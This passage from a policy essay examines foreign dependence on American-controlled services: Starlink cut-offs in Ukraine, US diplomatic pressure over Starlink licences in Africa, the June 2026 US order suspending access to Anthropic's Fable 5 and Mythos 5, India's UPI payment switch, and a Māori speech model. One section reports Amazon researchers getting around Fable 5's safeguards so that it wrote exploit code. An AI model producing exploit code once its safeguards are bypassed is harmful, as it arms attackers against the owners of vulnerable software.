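SpaceX could do this cheaply because it builds its own rockets and reuses their boosters, having first landed one in 2015. It says it launches more than 80% of the mass that reaches orbit, according to Fortune (2026). OneWeb, owned by the French company Eutelsat, and Amazon have both bought launches from SpaceX, so even its competitors have depended on it. In May 2026, Outlook Business reported that OneWeb had just over 600 satellites and that Amazon's Leo, which plans about 7,700, hadn't opened to the public. China's Spacesail had also launched far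 fewer satellites than SpaceX.

### The loss of coverage near Kherson

Ukraine asked Musk for Starlink two days after Russia invaded in February 2022, and he switched it on within ten hours. By September, Ukrainian soldiers were using it to talk to their commanders, watch video from drones and aim artillery.

According to a Reuters investigation republished by Insurance Journal (2025), Musk told a senior engineer in California to cut coverage in the southern region of Kherson and some other areas Russia had seized as Ukrainian troops advanced on Kherson late that month, and staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav as a result. Ukraine later retook both Beryslav and the city of Kherson.

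SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but didn't identify any errors. Musk didn't respond to Reuters. A few months before the report, he wrote on X, "We would never do such a thing."

The loss of coverage is well supported. Two Ukrainians who were in the area described it under their own names, although one remembered it lasting several hours and the other several days. The evidence that Musk ordered it comes from three unnamed people. One dated the order to 30 September, while the other two remembered only that it was around then.

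A more innocent explanation is that Starlink had never covered Russian-held territory and the troops moved beyond its edge. One of the named witnesses, the drone expert Maryna Tsirkun, said the signal failed as soldiers pushed towards land that Russia had seized, which fits this explanation as well as it fits an order. But Reuters' three sources said coverage had previously extended to Ukraine's pre-invasion border with Russia. SpaceX's coverage records could presumably settle the matter, but the company didn't answer Reuters' questions about the incident.

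An earlier story about Crimea is often confused with this one. In his 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast, which stopped a Ukrainian drone attack on Russian ships. According to Snopes (2023), Musk said that Starlink had never been active there and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it, and Isaacson then agreed that the Ukrainians had only thought they had coverage.

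The corrections don't quite match. The one in the Washington Post, quoted in Jalopnik's *Musk Turned Off Starlink In Crimea Before Ukraine Attack On Russia*, says Musk had "already disabled" coverage near the coast before the attack. That implies he had turned coverage off, whereas Musk says it was never on. He later added that American sanctions barred him from offering service in Crimea without permission, and that he would have activated it if President Biden had told him to.

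If Musk is right about Crimea, he declined to extend service there rather than cutting it off. The Kherson shutdown was a cut-off if Reuters' sources are right and Ukraine hadn't broken the terms of use. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had never intended Starlink for offensive purposes and had taken steps to prevent such use. Reuters couldn't establish whether the Kherson shutdown was one of those steps. In any case, turning off service to a whole area also stops people who are using it for ordinary messages.

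Reuters' sources thought Musk feared that Ukrainian advances would provoke a Russian nuclear attack. Some senior American officials had the same fear, so it may have been reasonable. But governments normally decide how much nuclear risk to accept in a war, and neither Ukrainian nor American voters had given Musk that decision. SpaceX's shareholders can't easily restrain him either. SpaceX told investors in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that he would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the share sale.

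Ukraine's government responded by trying to charm Musk. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister who had first asked for Starlink, said publicly that November that he trusted it. Ukraine had little to gain from a quarrel because it had no comparable service. Its position probably improved in mid-2023, when the US Department of Defense signed a contract to pay for Starlink in Ukraine. Cutting Ukraine off again would then have meant disappointing one of SpaceX's biggest customers.

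### When the whole network failed

On 24 July 2025, Starlink stopped working around the world for several hours. A Ukrainian commander wrote that it was "down across the entire front" and reported two and a half hours later that it was back. SpaceX blamed an internal software problem.

Soldiers near Kherson in 2022 could not tell whether a fault, sabotage or a decision to cut them off had caused their outage, and the immediate harm is the same in each case. But SpaceX has a strong incentive to repair faults quickly, because a worldwide failure affects all its paying customers. It can deny service to one region for months and lose very little money. Contracts and political pressure may deter a deliberate cut-off, but they can't prevent software errors. A working backup from another company protects against both. Radosław Sikorski, Poland's foreign minister, has said that in wartime "you want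 duplicated systems", even though they cost more.

### Tariffs and licences in Africa

Starlink generally needs a licence and permission to use radio frequencies before it can operate legally in a country. A government has the most power over Starlink at this stage, much as India's telecoms regulator had over Free Basics. In early 2025, while Musk was running SpaceX and advising President Trump, American diplomats put pressure on several governments at this stage.

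On 2 April Trump announced a 50% tariff on goods from Lesotho, a country of about 2.3 million people that sold the United States $237 million in goods a year, many of them clothes. Mother Jones (2025) obtained a memo that the American embassy sent to Washington five days later about what Lesotho's ministers were offering in return for relief. The ministers promised to try to buy more American goods and were open to accepting people deported from the United States. They also said a licence for Starlink was nearly ready. Lesotho granted it within about two weeks of the tariff announcement, according to a letter in which House Oversight Democrats (2025) asked the State Department's inspector general to investigate.

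The tariff doesn't fully explain the licence. Musk had met Lesotho's prime minister in 2024, and by the time of the memo officials called the deal "essentially complete". The Washington Post obtained diplomatic cables in which the State Department urged countries to approve satellite companies, often naming Starlink. Cyprus Mail (2025) notes that the cables don't show the administration demanding favours for Starlink in exchange for lower tariffs, and The Independent adds that the Biden administration had also asked embassies to promote Starlink. The tariff most likely hurried Lesotho into finishing the deal on terms it might otherwise have argued about. ProPublica found embassy documents in which a large multinational complained that Starlink was exempt from rules its competitors had to follow. Local organisations quoted by Common Dreams called the licence "a betrayal".

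The pressure was more direct in Gambia. In February 2025 the American ambassador, Sharon Cromer, visited the communications minister, Lamin Jabbi, who hadn't yet approved Starlink's application. According to two people who were there and notes from the meeting, she mentioned that American projects in Gambia were under review, including one that funded $25 million of work on the electricity system. Jabbi's deputy took this as a veiled threat. In March, Cromer wrote to Gambia's president asking him to help get Starlink approved. Jabbi still hadn't approved the application when ProPublica published its account. The White House said Musk had nothing to do with deals involving Starlink, and the State Department said any patriotic American should want an American company to succeed abroad.

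Lesotho and Gambia had not yet licensed Starlink and didn't depend much on it. But Lesotho depended on selling clothes to Americans, and Gambia depended on American aid. The US government could use that dependence to help a company in an unrelated business, which fits Kwet's picture of state and corporate power working together better than Nayara's case does. A measure of dependence based only on internet access would have left out these ties to American trade and aid.

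South Africa, which surrounds Lesotho, still hadn't licensed Starlink in the spring of 2025. Under its rules, a company that holds a major telecoms licence must be 30% owned by historically disadvantaged groups, mainly Black South Africans. The aim is to give them a share of an industry from which apartheid excluded them. SpaceX didn't want to sell such a stake, and Musk, who grew up in South Africa, accused the government of racism against white people.

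In May 2025, two days after President Cyril Ramaphosa met Trump in Washington, the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, proposed a way round the rule. A foreign company could invest in things like training or local suppliers instead of selling shares. Critics saw this as a favour to Musk, but other South African industries already allowed it. Malatsi issued the final policy in December 2025, but Starlink still couldn't get a licence until the telecoms regulator changed its own rules.

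The ownership rule would give South Africans less control over Starlink than either side suggests. Shareholders with 30% of a local subsidiary would receive part of its profits, which is a reasonable way to share out money. But SpaceX would still control the satellites, so the rule would do little to prevent a cut-off.

### Who gains, and at what price

Starlink's supporters in Gambia had a good case too, because internet service there is slow and unreliable. Cromer argued that Starlink could improve education and make remote medical care possible, but these were predictions. The strongest evidence that the service is valuable is that customers are willing to pay for it. Subscriptions grew from 2.3 million in 2023 to 13.6 million in September 2026. Early in the war, Ukraine's government also relied on Starlink to reach state records stored in the cloud. Vadym Prystaiko, then Ukraine's ambassador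 to Britain, said that "the whole state was preserved".

Price limits who can benefit. SpaceX earned an average of 66 dollars a month from each subscriber in early 2026, down from 99 dollars in 2023, mainly because it had expanded abroad and added cheaper plans. About half of Gambians live on less than four dollars a day, or roughly 120 dollars a month, so a subscription at the average price would take more than half of their income. Prices vary by country, though, and a whole school could share one terminal.

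Kenya had some of Starlink's cheaper plans in 2024. Unlimited use cost 6,500 shillings a month (about 50 dollars), and 50 gigabytes cost 1,300 shillings, but customers also had to buy or rent a terminal. At the end of that year, the Communications Authority of Kenya counted fewer than 20,000 satellite subscribers in a country of more than 50 million people. Starlink was useful to some homes and businesses, but it hadn't brought most unconnected people online.

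Opponents in Gambia worried that Starlink would drive out local internet companies and then raise its prices. The telecoms industry provides at least a fifth of Gambia's tax revenue. In 2024, Starlink had announced that it would double its fees in Nigeria. A price rise would mainly hurt families whose local provider had closed in the meantime, since families that had no internet before Starlink would lose little except the cost of the terminal.

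### Can a government bind the owner?

Governments can seize Starlink terminals and block payments, so Musk was exaggerating when he wrote in 2021 that regulators who objected to the service "can shake their fist at the sky". In 2024 Cameroon and Namibia took action against Starlink for allegedly operating without permission. SpaceX tells investors that it generally can't offer service in a country without a licence.

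These powers are much more useful for keeping Starlink out than for making it stay. If SpaceX stopped serving Lesotho, a judge there could fine its local company and perhaps take some equipment, but couldn't order anyone in California to restore the signal. A government could insist on a contract with penalties for withdrawal, but SpaceX would agree only if that government were a valuable enough customer. Even Italy hesitated when it considered Starlink for official communications. A person familiar with President Sergio Mattarella's views told Reuters that Italy needed "assurances that we can't be shut down".

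The United States has more legal power over SpaceX than any other country does. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires each state to authorise and supervise what its companies do in space, and American regulators license Starlink's satellites. But the US government also depends on SpaceX, and had about $22 billion in contracts with the company in 2025. During a quarrel with Trump that year, Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. He withdrew the threat, but NASA lawyers had already felt obliged to examine whether it counted as notice to end the contract. Lori Garver, a former deputy head of the agency, said the government needed "contractual assurances" of its own.

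SpaceX also has a commercial reason to behave predictably. It warns in its prospectus that foreign governments may avoid a company they see as "closely aligned with the U.S. government or military", according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026). A cut-off that looked political could drive away customers in many countries, as long as they had another network to join.

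Competing constellations would give Starlink users an alternative, but switching would still cost money. A Starlink terminal doesn't work with OneWeb's or Amazon's satellites, so a hospital that wanted to switch during an emergency would first need new equipment. Competition protects users best if they install a second system in advance, and poor countries are the least able to pay for two.

The nationality of the second system also matters. A ministry with both Starlink and Amazon terminals would be fairly safe from a decision by Musk, but the US government could order both companies to stop service. OneWeb or Spacesail would protect it better from such an order, although the ministry would then depend partly on Europe or China.

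## The US suspension of foreign access to Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 didn't return until 1 July.

Three days before the order, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work, such as finding weaknesses in their own software.

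### Eighteen days in June

The order came in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times published its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model to any country, or giving it to any "foreign person" anywhere, including the United States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the department set a 90-minute deadline.

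The letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm Washington time on a Friday, and the company announced the shutdown the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It later said that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A website can usually detect which country a request comes from, but the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, so Anthropic would have had to distinguish a Kenyan student in Boston from her American classmates. Many people also use Claude through another company's software, in which case Anthropic may know only which company sent the request.

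Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 for organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

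Foreign users of Mythos 5 had to wait longer. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, that it had restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government about its other partners, at home and abroad. The licence requirement had ended by then, but it was apparently still waiting for the government's agreement. The next day Anthropic announced that access to both models was restored, but did not make clear whether this included the foreign partners. In mid-July S&P Global (2026) described the restriction as "partially reversed".

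### How using a chatbot became an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of technical knowledge as well as goods. It usually makes new controls by publishing a rule and inviting comments. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the bureau can avoid the delay of this process by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once. The bureau had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes applying export controls to AI models and to providing access to them as unprecedented.

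The order applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. If an American company gives controlled technology to an Indian engineer in San Francisco, the law can treat that as an export to India. The rule doesn't apply to American citizens or lawful permanent residents, so an Indian engineer with a green card could have kept using Fable 5 under the order, but one on a temporary work visa could not. Rozenshtein pointed out that a control on foreign staff might exclude some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

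It is less clear that an ordinary user of Claude receives any technology. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, most clearly count as technology, but they stay on the company's servers and the user gets only an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release of technology is "a considerable stretch". The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export regulations, and it explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone doesn't count as a release. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access by foreigners, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

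The government could reply that access eventually gives away the technology. In distillation, a rival sends a model a vast number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay answers that the deemed export rule doesn't cover the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the original code.

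Rozenshtein suggests another basis for the order: some answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. This seems a better argument, but it supports blocking those answers. It would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards couldn't block them reliably.

The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet his order also covered civilians in countries such as France. Rozenshtein nevertheless considered the legal framework plausible on its face, while the Harvard Law Review essay called the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June.

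These doubts did not help users on the night of 12 June, because Anthropic obeyed the order within hours despite disagreeing with it. Like Microsoft in the Nayara case, it had good reason to suspend the service first and argue about the law later. Tech Policy Press notes that under the government's apparent theory, an export can occur even when the model and the user are both in the United States, which makes it difficult for a company to serve any foreigner safely.

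### The disputed security risk

Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Its researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He said the company "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". An unnamed senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) also blamed the company's reaction to the warning.

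Anthropic replied that the technique revealed nothing unusual. It reported that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could also produce the demonstration. If so, the order denied foreign attackers very little, because they could get the same help elsewhere, including from a Chinese company.

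Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. Its first statement mentioned only the search for minor, known flaws and left out the code that demonstrated an exploit. During the suspension, the company trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. Anthropic says government testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong.

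The government has given much less detail. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House had asked Lutnick to provide the evaluations and say whether other models had passed the same test. They also asked what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). American legislators could put these questions to Lutnick in public, but foreign users had no comparable way to demand an answer.

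### What users lost

Most users lost relatively little. Anthropic's older models and its rivals' models stayed available, so a person who used Fable 5 to draft letters could carry on with Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had also been out for only three days, which left little time for anyone to come to depend on it. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access, but that figure doesn't measure the harm to each person.

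Mythos 5 users probably lost more, because Anthropic says no other model is as good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Before the order, Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, power and water, according to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Axios reported that the loss had "stunted" allies' ability to defend themselves against cyberattacks, but gave no example of an organisation that was attacked or left a vulnerability unfixed as a result. CEPA, a Washington think tank, also concluded that the order hurt defenders.

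The evidence about businesses is thin too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that software connected directly to the models might stop working, especially if it adopted the newest model automatically. The law firm advised them to find and reroute any such connections, but it didn't document an actual interruption. It is not established whether the suspension disrupted work in the Global South.

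The loss was limited partly because Lutnick named only two models. If he had named all of Anthropic's models, customers would have had to move to another company. If he had sent the same letter to OpenAI and Google, customers would have lost the obvious alternatives too. The timing also limited the loss, since companies would have built far more software around the model a year after its release.

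### What Washington promised its allies

The G7 summit in Evian, France, began three days after the order. President Emmanuel Macron told President Trump and the heads of several AI companies that if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch", it would harm both the companies and European economies. TechCrunch's *World leaders want American AI* reports that the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, raised similar concerns. Macron also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed, according to a story carried by the broadcaster WOKV. The National (2026) reported that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for close coordination with Washington but said that Europe had to catch up.

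Diplomats told Reuters that several delegations had discussed a plan, mainly with US commerce secretary Lutnick at the G7's opening dinner, to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The partners could be countries or companies. Lutnick's decision on 26 June to restore Mythos 5 to an approved list of organisations followed a similar idea, although he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Such a scheme would work best for governments already close to Washington. A country like Lesotho, which lacks that kind of access to the commerce secretary, might struggle to get its hospitals onto a list.

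India sought a broader promise at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that aims to build AI supply chains without China. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's technology ministry, said afterwards that American officials had told his delegation that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off". He described this as "an understanding" and added, "I think that was an assurance" (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*).

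The European Union got less than India did. It joined Pax Silica in late June after France dropped its objections. *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that the French had received informal guarantees that members wouldn't have to copy American export controls on chips, which matter to the European chip-equipment maker ASML. When Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign the Pax Silica declaration, his main request was a guarantee of future access to American chips and AI models. He didn't get it.

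The EU failed to get the guarantee even though it had something to offer. The United States wants European help in breaking China's hold on critical minerals, so each side depends on the other. In Emerson's terms, the EU could have used this to narrow the American power advantage. Instead it signed without the guarantee, which the United States now has less reason to give.

### What an informal assurance is worth

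Even if kept, the promise Krishnan described covers only access that a country already has, so it doesn't oblige the United States to provide the next model. Krishnan said that American officials were considering a way to review models before release. They could withhold a model from foreigners at that stage without cutting off anyone's existing access.

It is also unclear whether the officials who gave the assurance could bind the rest of the government. Kessler told Congress that his bureau's "is informed" letters don't require formal approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments. American diplomats could therefore promise India continued access in good faith, and the Commerce Department could still end it without asking them. The day after Krishnan spoke, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, "I reserve the right to reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements".

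The assurance has some value because breaking it would embarrass Washington and damage its relations with a large market for American AI. A published exemption for India would be stronger, since the department would have to withdraw it openly and Indian companies could cite it until then. A contract with an AI company would add less, because a company can't promise to disobey its own government.

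The earlier example for measuring dependence helps show how a country should respond to a promise like this. In that example, the country lost 75 from an unexpected cut-off, and a tested backup reduced the loss towards 40. If the chance of a cut-off is 10% a year, the backup saves up to 10% × (75 − 40) = 3.5 a year on average. If the assurance halves that chance, the backup still saves up to 1.75. A country that trusts the assurance could reasonably spend less on a backup, but it should keep one that costs less than 1.75 a year.

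### Is the fear of a "kill switch" overblown?

Engineers normally use "kill switch" to mean an emergency stop, like the systems that shut down a refinery in dangerous conditions. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) discusses how one might work for a hazardous AI system. Foreign governments use the term for Washington's ability to cut off their access to a service. A government that can stop a dangerous model can usually stop a harmless one too. Anthropic accepts that the US government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

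Nick Reiners thinks European fears of the second kind are overblown. He describes the June order as a "kneejerk response" to a reported security problem, made with the only tool the administration had. He argues that the White House could coerce its allies, if it wanted to, without ordering some of the most profitable US companies to stop selling to them.

The details of the case mostly support him. The shutdown affected Americans as much as Europeans. Washington lifted the controls fairly quickly, and there is no sign that it asked any foreign government for something in return. The administration has other means of pressure, such as the 50% tariff Trump announced on goods from Lesotho.

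But Reiners relies too much on the cost of a cut-off to deter one. The government stopped Anthropic's newest product even though the company was preparing to go public and investors had recently valued it at more than 900 billion dollars. Rozenshtein reports that there were no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models, and that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who was already in a dispute with Anthropic, welcomed the order. A hospital abroad could therefore lose an AI service because of a quarrel between an American company and American officials, without anyone in Washington having considered the hospital. Unlike victims of coercion, those affected would have nothing to negotiate about.

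The opposing argument is that a power to cut people off affects their decisions even when nobody uses it. The clearest evidence comes from the AI companies. An executive order of 2 June asked federal agencies to set up a voluntary system under which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. When a member of Congress asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools" at its disposal if they don't. That threat makes the system voluntary only in a limited sense. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) likewise argues that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend developers' main products with little warning.

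The effect on foreign governments is harder to isolate. Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026) describes the suspension as another boost for the EU's efforts to rely less on American technology. But the EU had unveiled a package of measures for this on 3 June, before Fable 5 was released to the public, so the suspension at most strengthened an existing policy.

Reiners agrees that the fear has consequences, and worries that it will push Europeans towards cheap open-weight models from China, which he considers comparable to American ones, although they trail the best by some months. He therefore wants Washington to guarantee access. This puts him closer to his opponents than his argument first suggests, because a guarantee is only worth giving if a sensible customer can't be sure of access without one.

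### Rules after June

The US seems to have issued no similar order against a hosted AI model as of early December 2026, but "is informed" letters are confidential. Anthropic's became public only because the company announced it and someone gave Bloomberg a copy. Reiners wrote in October that American controls on the most advanced models had "only tightened" since the G7 summit, but the report he links to as support is about the original order, which the government issued before the summit and has since lifted.

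Government influence over releases has probably increased in less formal ways. Anthropic has promised to give officials expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to tell them quickly about serious ways around its safeguards. Axios reported in June that a model from OpenAI had also gone through government reviews, which the company called unsustainable. These checks may well make a sudden recall less likely, which would benefit foreign users too, but they also give Washington a chance to hold a model back before anyone abroad uses it.

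Under the main new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security began on 19 November to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as closing a loophole that let Chinese companies rent abroad the chips they weren't allowed to buy.

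The same rule also affects several countries that aren't under embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying users with headquarters in the United States are exempt, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian competitor needs one.

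## India's payment system and a Māori speech model

A country can run some layers of its digital infrastructure itself, even though it can't rewrite American export rules. India does this for everyday payments through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which opened in 2016. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a non-profit company owned by banks and regulated by India's central bank, runs UPI. In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media has built its own speech-recognition tools to keep control of its language technology.

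### How a payment reaches a tea stall

UPI moves money directly from one bank account to another. When a customer in Ahmedabad buys tea for 20 rupees, she scans the stall's printed code with the PhonePe app, types the amount and enters her PIN. PhonePe sends the request to a partner bank, which forwards it to NPCI's central switch, the computer system that connects all the banks. The switch requests the account details linked to the stallholder's payment address from the bank behind his app. It then sends instructions to the customer's bank to deduct 20 rupees and to the stallholder's bank to add them. Each bank reports back to the switch, which confirms the payment to both apps, usually within seconds. Business Standard's *UPI outages* (2025) puts a typical payment at ten such "hops".

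The customer and the stallholder can use different apps and different banks because all of them connect to the same switch. The shared switch also makes it easier to start a new app, which can reach every merchant on UPI from its first day.

Indians made 24.72 billion UPI payments in November 2026, about 824 million a day, according to IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026). The month's total was worth 31.13 trillion rupees, roughly 330 billion dollars. In the first half of the year, UPI carried 86.7% of the non-cash payments counted by the central bank, but only 9.6% of their value. Large transfers go through a separate system, and the average UPI payment was 1,297 rupees, about 14 dollars, according to IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026). A failure of UPI would therefore hurt shoppers and small traders most.

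### American owners above an Indian switch

PhonePe belongs to the American retailer Walmart. Its main competitor, Google Pay, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. In October 2026 PhonePe handled 45.1% of UPI payments and Google Pay 31.9%, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026). More than three-quarters of the payments on this Indian-owned system began in American-owned apps.

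Even so, users can leave PhonePe very easily by installing another app, linking it to the same bank account and scanning the same codes. Rahul Chari, PhonePe's co-founder, argues that the apps are completely substitutable and that the risk to the whole system is "a solved engineering problem". He is right about a single user, but if PhonePe failed on an ordinary day, people would have to make some 370 million payments another way. His argument holds only if the other apps and their partner banks have enough spare capacity to handle them.

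Likewise, if the US government ordered Walmart and Alphabet to stop serving India, most UPI users would lose the app they normally pay with. The switch, the bank accounts and the merchants' codes would remain, so India could probably recover much faster than Nayara could have replaced its archive.

NPCI has tried to reduce this concentration. In November 2020 it announced that no outside app could handle more than 30% of UPI's volume over any three months. Apps above the limit had until the end of 2022 to comply. NPCI then extended the deadline by two years, and in December 2024 extended it again to 31 December 2026. People familiar with the matter told Business Standard at the end of November 2026 that a third, shorter extension was likely, although NPCI had not decided.

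The cap would stop an app at the limit from signing up new users, while existing users could continue using it. Without enforcement, market shares are changing slowly. Since October 2024, Google Pay's share has fallen by 5.5 percentage points and PhonePe's by 2.6. At that pace, Google Pay would drop below 30% within a year, but PhonePe would need more than a decade. Sameer Nigam, PhonePe's chief executive, says his company isn't keeping anyone out, because 450 million people use UPI and another 600 million have yet to join. Enforcing the cap would send many of those newcomers to smaller apps, but it would also prevent them from choosing the most popular one.

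Smaller apps lack money as well as users. Merchants have paid nothing for UPI payments for more than six years, so apps earn little from them and a rich parent company is a great advantage. In September 2026 India announced a fee of 0.4% on merchant payments above 2,000 rupees, which would cost a shop 20 rupees on a sale of 5,000. Retailers objected (VCCircle, *India considers delaying UPI payment fee rollout*, 2026), and NPCI postponed the fee from 15 October until after Diwali. It was still not in force at the end of November. The cap is also expected to be delayed, mainly because of the uncertainty over the fee, as NPCI wants the smaller apps to have income before it enforces the cap.

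However, the fee may not change the balance much. If apps earn a percentage of the payments they handle, PhonePe and Google Pay will earn the most. According to Business Today's *UPI MDR* (2026), the opposition politician Randeep Surjewala instead proposed charging dominant foreign companies 50 to 100 million dollars a year to take part in UPI. This would return some of the gains to India, but it wouldn't help small apps unless the government passed the money on to them.

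India still has far more influence over these companies than Kenya's regulator had over the cloud companies that Immaculate Kassait described. NPCI writes the rules of the switch, and PhonePe can't process a UPI payment without it. But NPCI also needs PhonePe, because a rule that annoyed hundreds of millions of customers would damage UPI. This mutual dependence helps explain why NPCI has never enforced the six-year-old cap.

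### When the switch slowed down

Users can't avoid a failure of UPI's switch by changing apps. UPI had three disruptions within 18 days in the spring of 2025. The Wire reported that NPCI attributed the first, on 26 March, to "intermittent technical issues" and the second, on 2 April, to problems at some banks. The effect on the day's total could be modest. UPI processed 550 million payments on 26 March, about 7% below that month's daily average, according to figures in Business Standard.

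The third disruption, on 12 April, was worse. About half of all payments failed during the first two hours and about a fifth during the next three, according to NPCI's account in India TV's *UPI outage caused due to certain banks says NPCI* (2025). If people tried to pay at a steady rate, roughly a third of attempts failed over the five hours. Kapronasia's *UPI outages in early 2025 indicate need for tighter controls and monitoring* describes the outage as the longest disruption in recent years.

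Banks had unintentionally overloaded the switch. When a bank isn't sure whether a payment has gone through, it can query the switch. On 12 April, some banks sent these queries repeatedly without waiting for a reply, and even asked about old payments, until the switch had too little capacity left for new payments. One participant in the system told Business Standard that nobody enforced the existing limits on such queries because UPI "works with trusted partners". NPCI then told banks to wait 90 seconds before the first query and to send no more than three in two hours (Free Press Journal's *NPCI Asks Banks To Monitor API Requests Sent To UPI*).

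The broker Angel One, in *UPI Outages Explained* (2025), calls the reliance on NPCI a "single point of failure". Indian ownership didn't help a shopkeeper whose customers couldn't pay that afternoon, but it meant that the organisation responsible was in India, under an Indian regulator, and could change the rules for every bank at once. No foreign government could have ordered the switch to be shut down.

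Anyone able to direct NPCI, possibly including an Indian government, could block payments to a protest group or a whole district, and changing apps wouldn't get round the block. The 2025 outages were not blocks of this kind, but India has moved this power from foreign companies to domestic institutions without making it any less concentrated. Cash and bank cards remain the practical protection, but they protect people less as fewer shops accept them and fewer customers carry them.

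### Three hundred hours of Māori speech

Te Hiku Media serves far fewer people than UPI. It broadcasts from Kaitaia in the far north of New Zealand and belongs to five iwi, or Māori tribes (RNZ). One of its main aims is to revive te reo Māori, the Māori language, which declined as English spread. In more than twenty years of broadcasting, it has built an archive of recordings of native speakers (1619 Education). Peter-Lucas Jones, who became its chief executive in 2012, worked on the speech model project with Keoni Mahelona.

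By 2017 Te Hiku had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews, but transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive (The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*). A computer could do it faster once it had been trained on recordings with accurate transcripts. So in 2018 Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in ten days, according to *Power to the People?* (2022), a paper on public participation in AI. Te Hiku and a local company, Dragonfly Data Science, built an automatic transcription tool, and later a synthetic Māori voice. Te Hiku then began a larger language project called Papa Reo.

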